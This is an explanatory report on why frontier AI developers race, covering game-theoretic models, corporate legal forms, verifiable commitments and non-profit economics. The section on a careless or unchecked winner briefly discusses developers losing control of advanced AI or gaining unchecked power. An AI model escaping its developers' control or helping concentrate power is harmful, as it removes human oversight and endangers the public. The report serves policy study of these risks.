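# How organisational form and verifiable commitments shape AI developers' incentives to race

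## What does racing mean here, and how could legal form or promises affect it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In September 2026 the heads of several such companies said publicly that development should slow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed his argument. Their companies kept competing. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (2026) listed two new Anthropic models, a new ChatGPT interface and a Google workplace agent released between 28 September and 8 October.

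Each AI company sets its own research schedule and release dates, as TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026) pointed out, so any of them could slow down immediately. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that do not, and it still has to live with whatever they build. Two kinds of remedy might help. A developer could take a legal form that makes winning matter less to it, such as a non-profit or a company whose investors do not fully control the board. Developers could also make promises that their rivals can check, so that none of them has to slow down merely trusting that the others will too.

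### What separates a race from ordinary competition

Economists call a contest a technological race when the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use that definition to examine what happens to safety. If testing a model properly takes money and months, a developer that skimps on testing improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to skimp too. Racing here means competition in which an AI developer gives up safety work or caution for speed because it fears that a rival will finish first.

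Much fierce competition is not racing in this sense. Two developers can compete over price, talent and capability while both keep up their testing, and Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing. Competition can also hurt the companies but benefit everybody else. In a price war, the sellers would be better off if they all held back, but their customers get cheaper goods. When developers race by cutting back on safety, outsiders end up worse off too.

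Drug makers, like AI developers, gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make an established industry bear much more of the cost of its failures. They doubt that these pressures are as strong in AI, because buyers and regulators struggle to judge how safe a model is, and a large enough accident would cost more than any developer could pay in compensation. The harm from a careless winner therefore also falls on people who never bought its product and on the rivals it beat, so a developer that comes second gets little protection from having been cautious.

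Whether AI developers are in such a race is partly an empirical question. There has to be an advantage in being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, since they can build on the leader's research and know more about the market when they enter it. A developer may also race simply to stay ahead, with no final invention in view. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants leaned more towards the unsafe option when they were behind and responded to what their opponent had just done, which suggests that a rival's position matters as well as a taste for risk. Volunteers in a simple game are very different from a board of directors, but they behaved as the definition would lead one to expect.

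### A careless winner and an unchecked winner

A race can end badly in two ways. A careless winner may release or lose control of a system that it never made safe. Even a careful winner may end up with a monopoly over advanced AI, meaning that it alone controls the most capable systems and no rival, court or government can check it.

Both governments and companies can race. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, includes "state-like actors" in its definition, and some of the clearest thinking about how a race might end concerns states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes war between great powers, loss of control and concentration of power as successive barriers to any state trying to win a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A state that avoids losing control must still face the question of what anyone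 should do with so much power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) puts more weight on loss of control, and warns the United States against provoking a race with China "that all humanity could lose". Companies do not go to war with one another, but one could lose control of a model or end up with too much power.

Reducing the pressure to hurry can make it easier for one firm to dominate, and preventing dominance can increase the pressure to hurry. Askell and colleagues cite research which found that races without a finishing line tend to collapse into monopoly, and they note that a leader far in front has less reason to trade safety for speed. A long lead makes carelessness less likely but removes the rivals who might have restrained the leader. Merging the top projects would have much the same effect. Publishing code and trained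 models makes it harder for one firm to dominate, but it also makes the contest closer and leaves more developers feeling pressed to hurry.

Even shared safety rules raise the difficulty. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when Amodei proposed that the leading companies coordinate on common standards, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, replied that a handful of labs in one country would be deciding how fast the technology should advance. Gomez's point is fair, though he leads a smaller competitor and has an interest in making it.

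### Who appoints, who profits and who can sue

An organisation's legal form determines three things that bear on racing: who picks the directors, who may take the profit, and who can sue if the organisation abandons its purpose. The answers below apply to the United States and, for companies, follow the law of Delaware, where about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated.

| Form | Who appoints the directors | Who may receive profit | Who can sue to enforce the purpose |
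|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit or charity | Usually the existing board | Nobody; any surplus stays with the purpose | Mainly the state attorney general |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders | Nobody, as there is no public purpose; shareholders may sue over harm to the company |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders who together own 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less |
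| Capped-profit company (OpenAI, 2019) | The non-profit parent, which controls the company | Investors up to a cap; the non-profit above it | Mainly the attorney general, by way of the parent |
| PBC overseen by a trust (Anthropic) | Shareholders and the trust | Shareholders, but not the trustees | The same shareholders as in any other PBC |

The non-distribution constraint sets a non-profit apart from other organisations. A non-profit may earn a profit and pay salaries, but it may not pay its surplus to owners, members or managers. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, Professor Dammann of the University of Texas calls this constraint the form's key characteristic, and Professor Dorff of UCLA adds that a non-profit's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose. The constraint matters for racing because the people in charge cannot take a share of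 the surplus from winning. They may still badly want to win, for the prestige or because they believe they would develop AI more safely than anyone else.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary company. Its legal form imposes no duty to be careful when care is unprofitable, though it does not oblige directors to cut corners either, since accidents are bad for business and courts give boards considerable discretion. Under Delaware's Revlon doctrine, the directors of a listed company facing a takeover must in certain conditions sell to the highest bidder. Dammann thinks this rule probably does not apply to public benefit corporations (PBCs), though nobody has tested this in court.

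Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI has adopted it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper on the release of AI models, points to the form's main attraction, which is that directors gain clearer legal standing to put the public benefit ahead of shareholders' returns.

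The statute mostly gives directors permission and does little to compel them. A director's decision about the balance stands if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest and did not do something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Members of the public have no claim on the directors, however much the company affects them. Shareholders can sue, but in an unlisted company worth $100 billion they would need to hold $2 billion of stock between them. In an ordinary company, as Open Casebook notes, a shareholder needs no minimum holding to sue on the company's behalf. So the law that adds a public purpose also restricts who can sue over it, and the shareholders who can are the people least likely to object to too much profit.

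OpenAI devised the capped-profit company in 2019 so that it could raise capital while its non-profit stayed in control. Early investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would receive anything above that. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, a 2025 paper, records that the company also had a legal duty to pursue its parent's mission. A cap ought to weaken the incentive that enormous returns create, but this one still allowed very large returns. Dorff called a hundredfold gain an exceptional rate of return.

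Anthropic's safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors to its board. Anthropic has also promised to consult the trust on changes to its safety policy and to send it reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of such policies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* describes a more drastic arrangement, in which a trust run by a committee of randomly selected members of the public holds a "golden share" that can outvote all other shares. Both arrangements work by letting a trust choose or outvote the people in charge, and neither gives the public a right to sue.

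### Kinds of promise

A unilateral commitment is a promise to act in a stated way whatever rivals do. Anthropic made one in September 2023, when it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptably low.

A conditional commitment applies only if rivals act, or can be shown to act, in a stated way. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

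A commitment is binding if a court or regulator can enforce it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Anthropic's founding certificate, which names the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This binds the directors, but public benefit corporation (PBC) law imposes only loose obligations.

A verifiable commitment is a promise that outsiders, including rivals, can tell is being kept or broken soon enough to respond. Amodei tried to make one in his September essay. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and staff. They could check whether the company was following its own safety rules.

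A promise can have several of these properties but lack the one that matters. The purpose in Anthropic's certificate is binding, but nobody could tell at a given time whether the company had breached it. Embedded evaluators make a breach easier to spot, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and can presumably withdraw them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told reporters that such audits remain "company-controlled" until the companies firm up their commitments and publish them. OpenAI's charter clause leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to success. A promise not to release a named model before a named date would be much easier to check, though it would not cover the company's internal use of the model. TechRadar reported in September that no company backing the slowdown had made such a promise.

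### Two routes to a slower race

Legal form might change what a developer wants. Verifiable commitments might change what it expects its rivals to do. Askell and colleagues set out a small model in which both appear. A developer either takes care or cuts corners, and so does its rival. Let *p* be the probability that the developer gives to its rival's taking care. Let *a* be the value to the developer if both take care, *b* if it takes care alone, *c* if it cuts corners alone, and *d* if both cut corners. Taking care is the better choice when

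*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Legal form changes the four values, while a credible promise from the rival changes *p*. Suppose *a* is 8, *b* is 0, *c* is 10 and *d* is 3. Both developers would rather both be careful than both cut corners, since each gets 8 instead of 3. But each does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, getting 10 instead of 8 if the rival is careful and 3 instead of 0 if it is not. In a single round, then, no promise helps, however believable, because even a developer certain that its rival will be careful does better by cutting corners.

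If the developer takes a legal form that makes a reckless victory worth less to it, so that *c* falls from 10 to 6, taking care becomes the better choice once *p* is above 0.6. A checkable promise could then change what the developer does by raising its confidence from 0.5 to 0.9.

Developers compete again with every new model, so one that expects its rival to notice a breach and retaliate has a reason to keep its commitment now, even with the first set of numbers. The definition of a verifiable commitment should include how quickly a breach can be detected, because a rival that learns of one two years later can no longer respond usefully.

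Legal form may not change the values at all. Lévesque compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest because their industry needs vast amounts of capital. If so, a company's choice of form would not affect the race.

A legal form that rivals could observe and trust would both change what the developer wants and let its rivals know. PBC status is a weak signal of this kind because the Delaware Code requires a statement on the public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders; publication and outside certification are optional. Amodei puts more weight on conduct than on form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread because they attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them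 choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in defending the company, but he concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

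## Why do developers race even when they fear the result?

A developer can fear a disaster and still race, because its own caution does not protect it from a disaster caused by a careless rival. Much of the later work on this problem builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, each developer chooses a level of care anywhere from none to complete safety, so one can calculate how careful the leader can be and still win.

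### How much care a lead allows

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent and money, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels have no effect, because only the first AI counts.

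A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. A company might have a high enmity without disliking its rival, because losing would ruin it or because its leaders distrust what the rival would do with the technology.

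Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking therefore pays when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*

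which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can raise its safety to

*s* = Δ/*e*

before the second team has a reason to overtake it. If the lead is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is only 0.25, so the race ends in disaster three times out of four. The second team could win by cutting its safety to 0.05, but its expected payoff would be 0.05, the same as if it let the leader win. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise the leader's safety to 0.5.

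Both teams know these odds, and both would do better if they agreed to take complete precautions. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1, while the second team's would rise from 0.05 to 0.2. But the second team could then break the agreement and win with a safety level just under 0.8, for a payoff of almost 0.8. The leader expects this, so it cuts its own precautions first.

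Adding teams makes matters worse because it tends to narrow the gap at the top. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.8, the formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives an average chance of disaster of 79% with two teams and 90% with five. The danger shrinks when capability matters more than corner-cutting, since a team then gains little by skimping. (What the teams know about one another also matters, and more knowledge can increase the risk.)

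These results depend on the strong assumptions that precautions always slow development, the fastest team always wins, and there is only one prize. If some safety work also made a model more useful, or if the runner-up could still build a good business, the leader could take more care than Δ/*e*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that a windfall clause, an advance promise to share very large profits, would help for a related reason, because it lowers the effective enmity.

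### When only one developer is public-spirited

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal enmity only as a possible refinement. Unequal enmity matters here because a non-profit might mind losing the race less than an ordinary company does. The derivation below is this report's own but uses their payoffs.

Let the leader's enmity be *e*<sub>L</sub> and the follower's *e*<sub>F</sub>. The follower decides whether to overtake by comparing *s* − Δ with (1 − *e*<sub>F</sub>) × *s*, so the leader's safety is

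*s* = Δ/*e*<sub>F</sub>

The leader's own enmity, *e*<sub>L</sub>, does not appear because the leader would rather win even if *e*<sub>L</sub> were 0. Suppose the follower has settled on a safety level *t*. The leader can go as fast as the follower while taking more care, so it can win with a safety level of about *t* + Δ. Winning is then worth about *t* + Δ to the leader, which is more than the (1 − *e*<sub>L</sub>) × *t* it gets from letting the follower win.

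Suppose the lead is again 0.2, the leader's enmity is 0.2 and the follower's is 0.8. The leader's safety is then 0.25, the same as when both teams had an enmity of 0.8. If the hostile team leads and the public-spirited team follows, the leader can be completely safe. So turning the front-runner into a non-profit would change little while an ordinary company was close behind. A follower with a public-spirited legal form could do more good, provided the leader knew that it was public-spirited, because an unsure leader would have to allow for the worse case.

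When several rivals trail the leader, each one limits the leader's safety level, and the leader has to stay within the lowest limit. A rival 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5. Another rival 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 allows only 0.3, so the rival further behind forces the leader to hurry.

Two qualifications apply. If the teams choose at the same time, any safety level from Δ up to Δ/*e*<sub>F</sub> is stable, meaning that neither team gains by changing its choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues, like the derivation above, use the safest of these levels. The second, more important qualification is that a leader's public spirit makes no difference only because the leader cannot make a binding commitment.

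If the leader could commit unilaterally to complete safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and would have no reason to go lower. The leader would lose the race, but with an enmity of 0.2 it would value that outcome at about 0.64, compared with 0.25 from winning. Any leader with an enmity below about 0.69 would prefer to lose this way. But unless that commitment were binding, the leader could win by relaxing its precautions very slightly once the follower had settled on a level just under 0.8. A follower that expected this would cut its safety further. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to success could reduce the pressure to cut safety, but only if the other project believed it.

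Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, also finds that one careful developer is not enough, though for a different reason. In this model, every developer's technology can cause the catastrophe, so the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone. A more careful competitor lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its restrictions to match. All the developers end up as reckless as the one that most values winning relative to avoiding the catastrophe. Changing one company's legal form would then help only if that company had been the one setting the risk.

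### More firms, and a prize worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited money and computing power between speed and safety. Devoting more to speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while devoting more to safety lowers the risk of "doom", meaning an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI. A faster firm is more likely to win the race, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it is certain to win.

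If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and doom is more likely when it arrives. This result holds for a fixed total and does not cover the case where a new firm brings in money that would otherwise have been spent outside AI.

In the paper's analysis, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

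An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm would lose 30, and that otherwise the winner gets 10. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10. A firm that stays out while a rival goes ahead expects −15, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects −12.5, which is still a loss but a smaller one than if it stays out.

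This reasoning holds only if the firm's entry adds little to the danger. With these numbers, joining stops being worthwhile if it pushes the chance of catastrophe above about 57%. A small developer that copies the leaders may be right to think its presence makes little difference, but a leading company, whose releases set the pace for everyone else, has much less reason to think so.

By the same logic, if one company convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A rival that has made such a commitment is less likely to arrive first, and less likely to cause a catastrophe if it does, so beating it is less urgent. The follower also becomes more careful in the example of the leader that steps back, but that leader gives up the prize for certain, whereas a firm that only slows down keeps some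 chance of winning. In both cases the commitment has to be convincing, because a mere promise gives rivals no reason to slow down.

Bueno de Mesquita also suggests why AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. Rules that bind the whole industry reduce the pressure on each firm to give up safety for speed, so a firm may want them out of self-interest. A call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that a company is public-spirited, though it may still be sincere.

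Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, more resources reduce the risk of doom once AGI arrives, because firms put some of them into safety. Above it, more resources increase the risk. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer and a race between a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in both safety and new capability.

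Consolidation can also help, since firms put less into speed when there are fewer of them, but it leaves fewer rivals to restrain the winner. A public project that puts safety first can help too, both by offering a safer path to AGI and by encouraging private firms to be more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each of these policies improves welfare only in some environments.

In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, any developer can trigger the catastrophe, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness. As the field grows, a small increase in boldness is less likely to change who wins, so each developer gains less from it, while a catastrophe remains almost as bad. This result holds only when winning is worth fairly little compared with avoiding catastrophe. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two competitors are worse than three only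 if the most reckless developer values winning less than avoiding catastrophe.

The two results are compatible, but together they make it hard to say that fewer frontier developers would always be safer. In one, firms split a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In the other, a developer that shows restraint loses only competitive strength. Real developers face some of both tradeoffs, so going from five companies to two might improve safety in one way and reduce it in the other.

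### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues' model was one under its original payoffs, because each developer did better by cutting corners whatever its rival did, even though both preferred mutual care to mutual corner-cutting. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, a player that expects the other to be careful prefers to be careful too. Lowering the payoff for a reckless victory from 10 to 6 turned the model into an assurance game.

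This difference affects how a commitment should be designed. A promise needs a penalty behind it in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each developer only needs to be convinced that the other will be careful, so outside checks alone could stop the race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shows that either game can arise. The players in its model are two countries, but the structure also fits two companies. Each player develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to develop AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one player accelerates, the slower player has a chance *x* of coming first, where *x* is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both players' payoffs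 fall by *c* because of the extra danger.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a player's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game when the left side is smaller than *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The left side is then 20. The table gives one player's expected payoff for a cost below that figure and for a cost above it.

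| What the players do | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It races against a careful rival | 70 | 50 |
| It is careful against a racing rival | 30 | 10 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, a player does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When the cost is 30, a player does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. In both cases, once the rival races, everyone bears the full cost, and a player can't reduce it by being careful. This follows from the assumption that one racer causes as much danger as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions that future work could relax. If a second racer added more than 20 to the cost, a player would do better by being careful even if its rival raced.

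*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, argues that the race is probably an assurance game. It responds to commentator Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence would work only if people put the chance of doom well above 50%. In the essay's model, each side either builds superintelligence or does not. If neither builds it, both get 0. If both build it, each is equally likely to win. A winner whose AI is safe gains *W*, and the other side loses *W*. If the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability *q*, both sides lose *D*.

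If the rival refrains, building is worth (1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *D*. This is negative, so that refraining is better, when

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, a developer should prefer mutual restraint to building alone only if *q* exceeds 50%, as Ash supposed. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, so both estimates are at or above the threshold on the nine-to-one assumption.

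But a developer just above the threshold would need to be almost certain that its rival will refrain before doing so itself. Under the same payoffs, refraining is better only if the developer's confidence that its rival will also refrain exceeds (1 − *q*) × *W*/(*q* × *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the chance of doom at 12% needs to be about 81% confident, while one that puts it at 20% needs to be only about 44% confident.

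Ash also worried about how terrible it would be to lose. The essay is right that this does not turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make restraint harder. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the chance of doom at 20% needs to be 62% confident that others will hold back, instead of 44%, before it does the same. Fear of losing can therefore keep a race going even when everyone in it would prefer to stop.

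People can also disagree about the value of winning. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an executive may see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less indefinitely. For that executive, *W* could equal or exceed *D*, which would put the threshold at 50% or higher. Two executives with the same estimate of the danger could therefore be in games with different payoffs.

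The essay and the RAND report also differ in what they compare racing with. The essay compares it with not building at all, which gives both sides a payoff of 0 and forgoes any benefits of AI. The RAND report compares it with building more slowly, and assumes that AGI will eventually arrive and that the careful path adds no danger. This is closer to what the companies mean by pacing, which is slowing down rather than halting. In both cases, the type of game depends on how the shared danger compares with the private gain from coming first, and nobody has measured either well.

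*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the less hopeful argument that if one developer is going to race anyway, the other faces the catastrophe whether or not it races, so only the prize affects its choice. This fits a developer that is already convinced its rival will race regardless, but it leaves out the possibility that the rival is racing only because it expects the developer to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race, and because supporters of racing may overestimate what they would win.

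Public statements do little to settle which game the companies are in. Amodei, Altman and Musk say that development should slow, but players in both games prefer mutual care to mutual racing. The companies' racing does not settle it either. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that many people building AI very fast is different from going fast being in their interest. Grace compares them to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A company would show which game it was in by how it behaved once it was confident that its rivals had slowed, but so far no company has had reason for that confidence.

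### Waiting for a rival's mistake

A company can also gain by letting someone else go first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that must decide whether to release an AI product now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. If a product turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, that firm keeps more than half the market when the other arrives, perhaps because it has more user data or because its customers find it troublesome to switch.

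Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and private testing would always reveal which. A safe product earns a profit of 1 per period for the whole market, and an unsafe one costs the same amount. Each firm expects 0.225 if both wait and 0.175 if both release early, so both do better by waiting. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market a firm that released early would keep.

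| Market share an early firm keeps | Payoff from releasing early while the rival waits | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.260 | 0.090 | Both release early |
| 65% | 0.193 | 0.158 | Each releases early only if it expects the other to |
| 60% | 0.170 | 0.180 | Both wait |

With a share of 80% the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and with 65% they are in an assurance game. Choi and colleagues call the early releases in the assurance game a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". So the same two firms, with equally dangerous products, can be in either game depending on how loyal customers are to whichever firm releases first. A rule that made it easier for customers to switch could slow such a race as much as a change in the firms' values.

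Firms have an incentive to wait when private testing is poor and their products carry similar risks. A firm can then learn from a rival's release, at no cost, whether its own product is safe. Each would prefer the other to release first, and sometimes neither releases early, even though they would earn more in total if both did. When the firms weigh both periods equally and an unsafe product costs as much as a safe one earns, they move from racing towards waiting as the probability that a product is unsafe rises. Above about 73%, neither firm releases early, and they would not want to even if they could coordinate.

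Similarity between products also makes an early release more tempting when testing is good enough that firms do not need to learn from each other. If one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so a firm that waits can expect a competitor to have already taken most of the market. Frontier developers use similar methods, so they might learn quickly from one another's failures but also rush when they think the technology is safe.

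Choi and colleagues also calculate that a firm should pay for the same fraction of the harm from an unsafe product as it would collect of the benefit from a safe one. If customers gain three times as much as the firm from a safe product, the firm should pay for a quarter of the damage from an unsafe one. This rule aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm still gains by getting ahead of the other, so liability alone does not end the race.

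Waiting has value in this model because a failure is survivable and a firm can withdraw a bad product before it does more harm. That is realistic for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. But if a rival's mistake could be the catastrophe itself, nobody would be left to learn from it, and the incentive to wait would disappear. Choi and colleagues also treat an unreleased product as harmless while the firm tests it. But a developer could appear to be waiting while still racing, by using a powerful model internally to build its next one.

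## Does non-profit status change how organisations behave outside AI?

In the models of the race, the danger falls if the right developer cares less about winning. Non-profit status might make a developer care less, but too few organisations have built frontier AI to test this. Hospitals and nursing homes provide a much larger sample, because both non-profits and for-profit companies have run them for decades.

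### Giving up profit as a promise

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that non-profits exist largely because buyers cannot always tell whether they are getting what they paid for, a problem known as contract failure. Parents who pay a nursery in advance, for example, cannot easily tell whether it then hires cheaper, less competent teachers, and a nursing-home resident's family may not know that the staff use sedatives to keep patients quiet. No contract can list every such way to save money, and an owner who keeps the savings has a reason to make them. Non-profit managers are not allowed to keep the surplus, so they have less to gain by skimping and buyers can trust them more. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent law review article, still describes contract failure as the leading economic theory of why non-profits exist.

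*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns the argument into a model in which even a completely selfish founder might choose to run a non-profit. The founder first picks the legal form, and the firm then sells its product and collects the price. The founder chooses the quality, *q*, only after the sale, and a buyer who gets a shoddy product cannot prove it in court.

Quality costs *c*(*q*) to provide, and each improvement costs more than the last. Skimping also has a cost that is not financial. For each unit of quality withheld, the founder loses *b* in reputation or peace of mind. A for-profit founder keeps every dollar saved, and so raises quality until a little more would cost exactly as much as it is worth in reputation:

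*c*′(*q*) = *b*

A non-profit founder can take the surplus only as perquisites, such as a better office or a shorter working day. A dollar's worth of these is worth only *d* to the founder, where *d* is less than 1. Saving money is therefore less attractive, and the founder raises quality until

*c*′(*q*) = *b*/*d*

Since *b*/*d* is larger than *b*, the non-profit's quality is higher. Buyers can work this out in advance, so they pay a non-profit more.

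Suppose the best possible quality is 1, *c*(*q*) is *q*²/2, *b* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.5. The for-profit firm then chooses a quality of 0.4 and the non-profit 0.8. If buyers would pay 1 for a perfect product and 0.1 less for each 0.1 of missing quality, the two firms can charge 0.4 and 0.8. After all costs, including the damage to reputation, the selfish founder ends up with 0.08 from the for-profit firm and 0.16 from the non-profit, and so does better by giving up the right to take profit.

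If buyers would pay as much as 2 for a perfect product, the founder chooses the for-profit firm instead, because it gives the founder 1.08 and the non-profit gives only 0.66. The non-profit would still deliver better quality. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit.

The promise also fails if the founder can charge customers as a non-profit, then convert the firm and take the money. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law restricted conversions enough to make the promise fairly credible, though they acknowledged some abuses. Their model implies that the temptation to convert is greatest when a non-profit proves far more lucrative than its founders expected.

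### Managers who want something other than dividends

Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that non-profit status discourages skimping requires that skimping hurts the buyer, brings in money and has some non-financial drawback for the seller. Non-profit status reduces the financial gain and leaves the drawback in place. But if the reward for skimping is fame or power, the non-distribution constraint does not reduce it.

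Glaeser and Shleifer do not model such rewards, but their model can be extended to include them. Suppose that withholding a unit of quality gets the product out sooner and brings the manager prestige worth *g*, whatever the firm's legal form. Then *b* − *g* replaces *b* in both conditions. If *g* is 0.3 in the example above, quality falls to 0.1 in the for-profit firm and 0.2 in the non-profit. The non-profit still provides twice as much quality, but both levels are very low. Once *g* reaches 0.4, neither firm provides any.

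A sense of mission can weaken or strengthen the incentive to race. Someone devoted to good patient care has a high *b*, and Glaeser and Shleifer find that such people usually prefer to found non-profits. Non-profit status can therefore signal good intentions as well as weaken bad incentives. But someone whose mission is to build powerful AI before a less scrupulous rival does has a high *g*, and might be just as willing to forgo dividends.

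The board can't be counted on to restrain such a manager either. Non-profits often appoint directors who are donors or who have little interest in perks, which helps to limit spending on comfortable offices but does less to curb ambition that the directors share. Glaeser points out in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms* that these boards rarely answer to anyone outside the organisation, and argues that non-profits will often come to resemble workers' cooperatives. An AI non-profit run for the benefit of its researchers could be as eager to build the next model as a company run for its shareholders.

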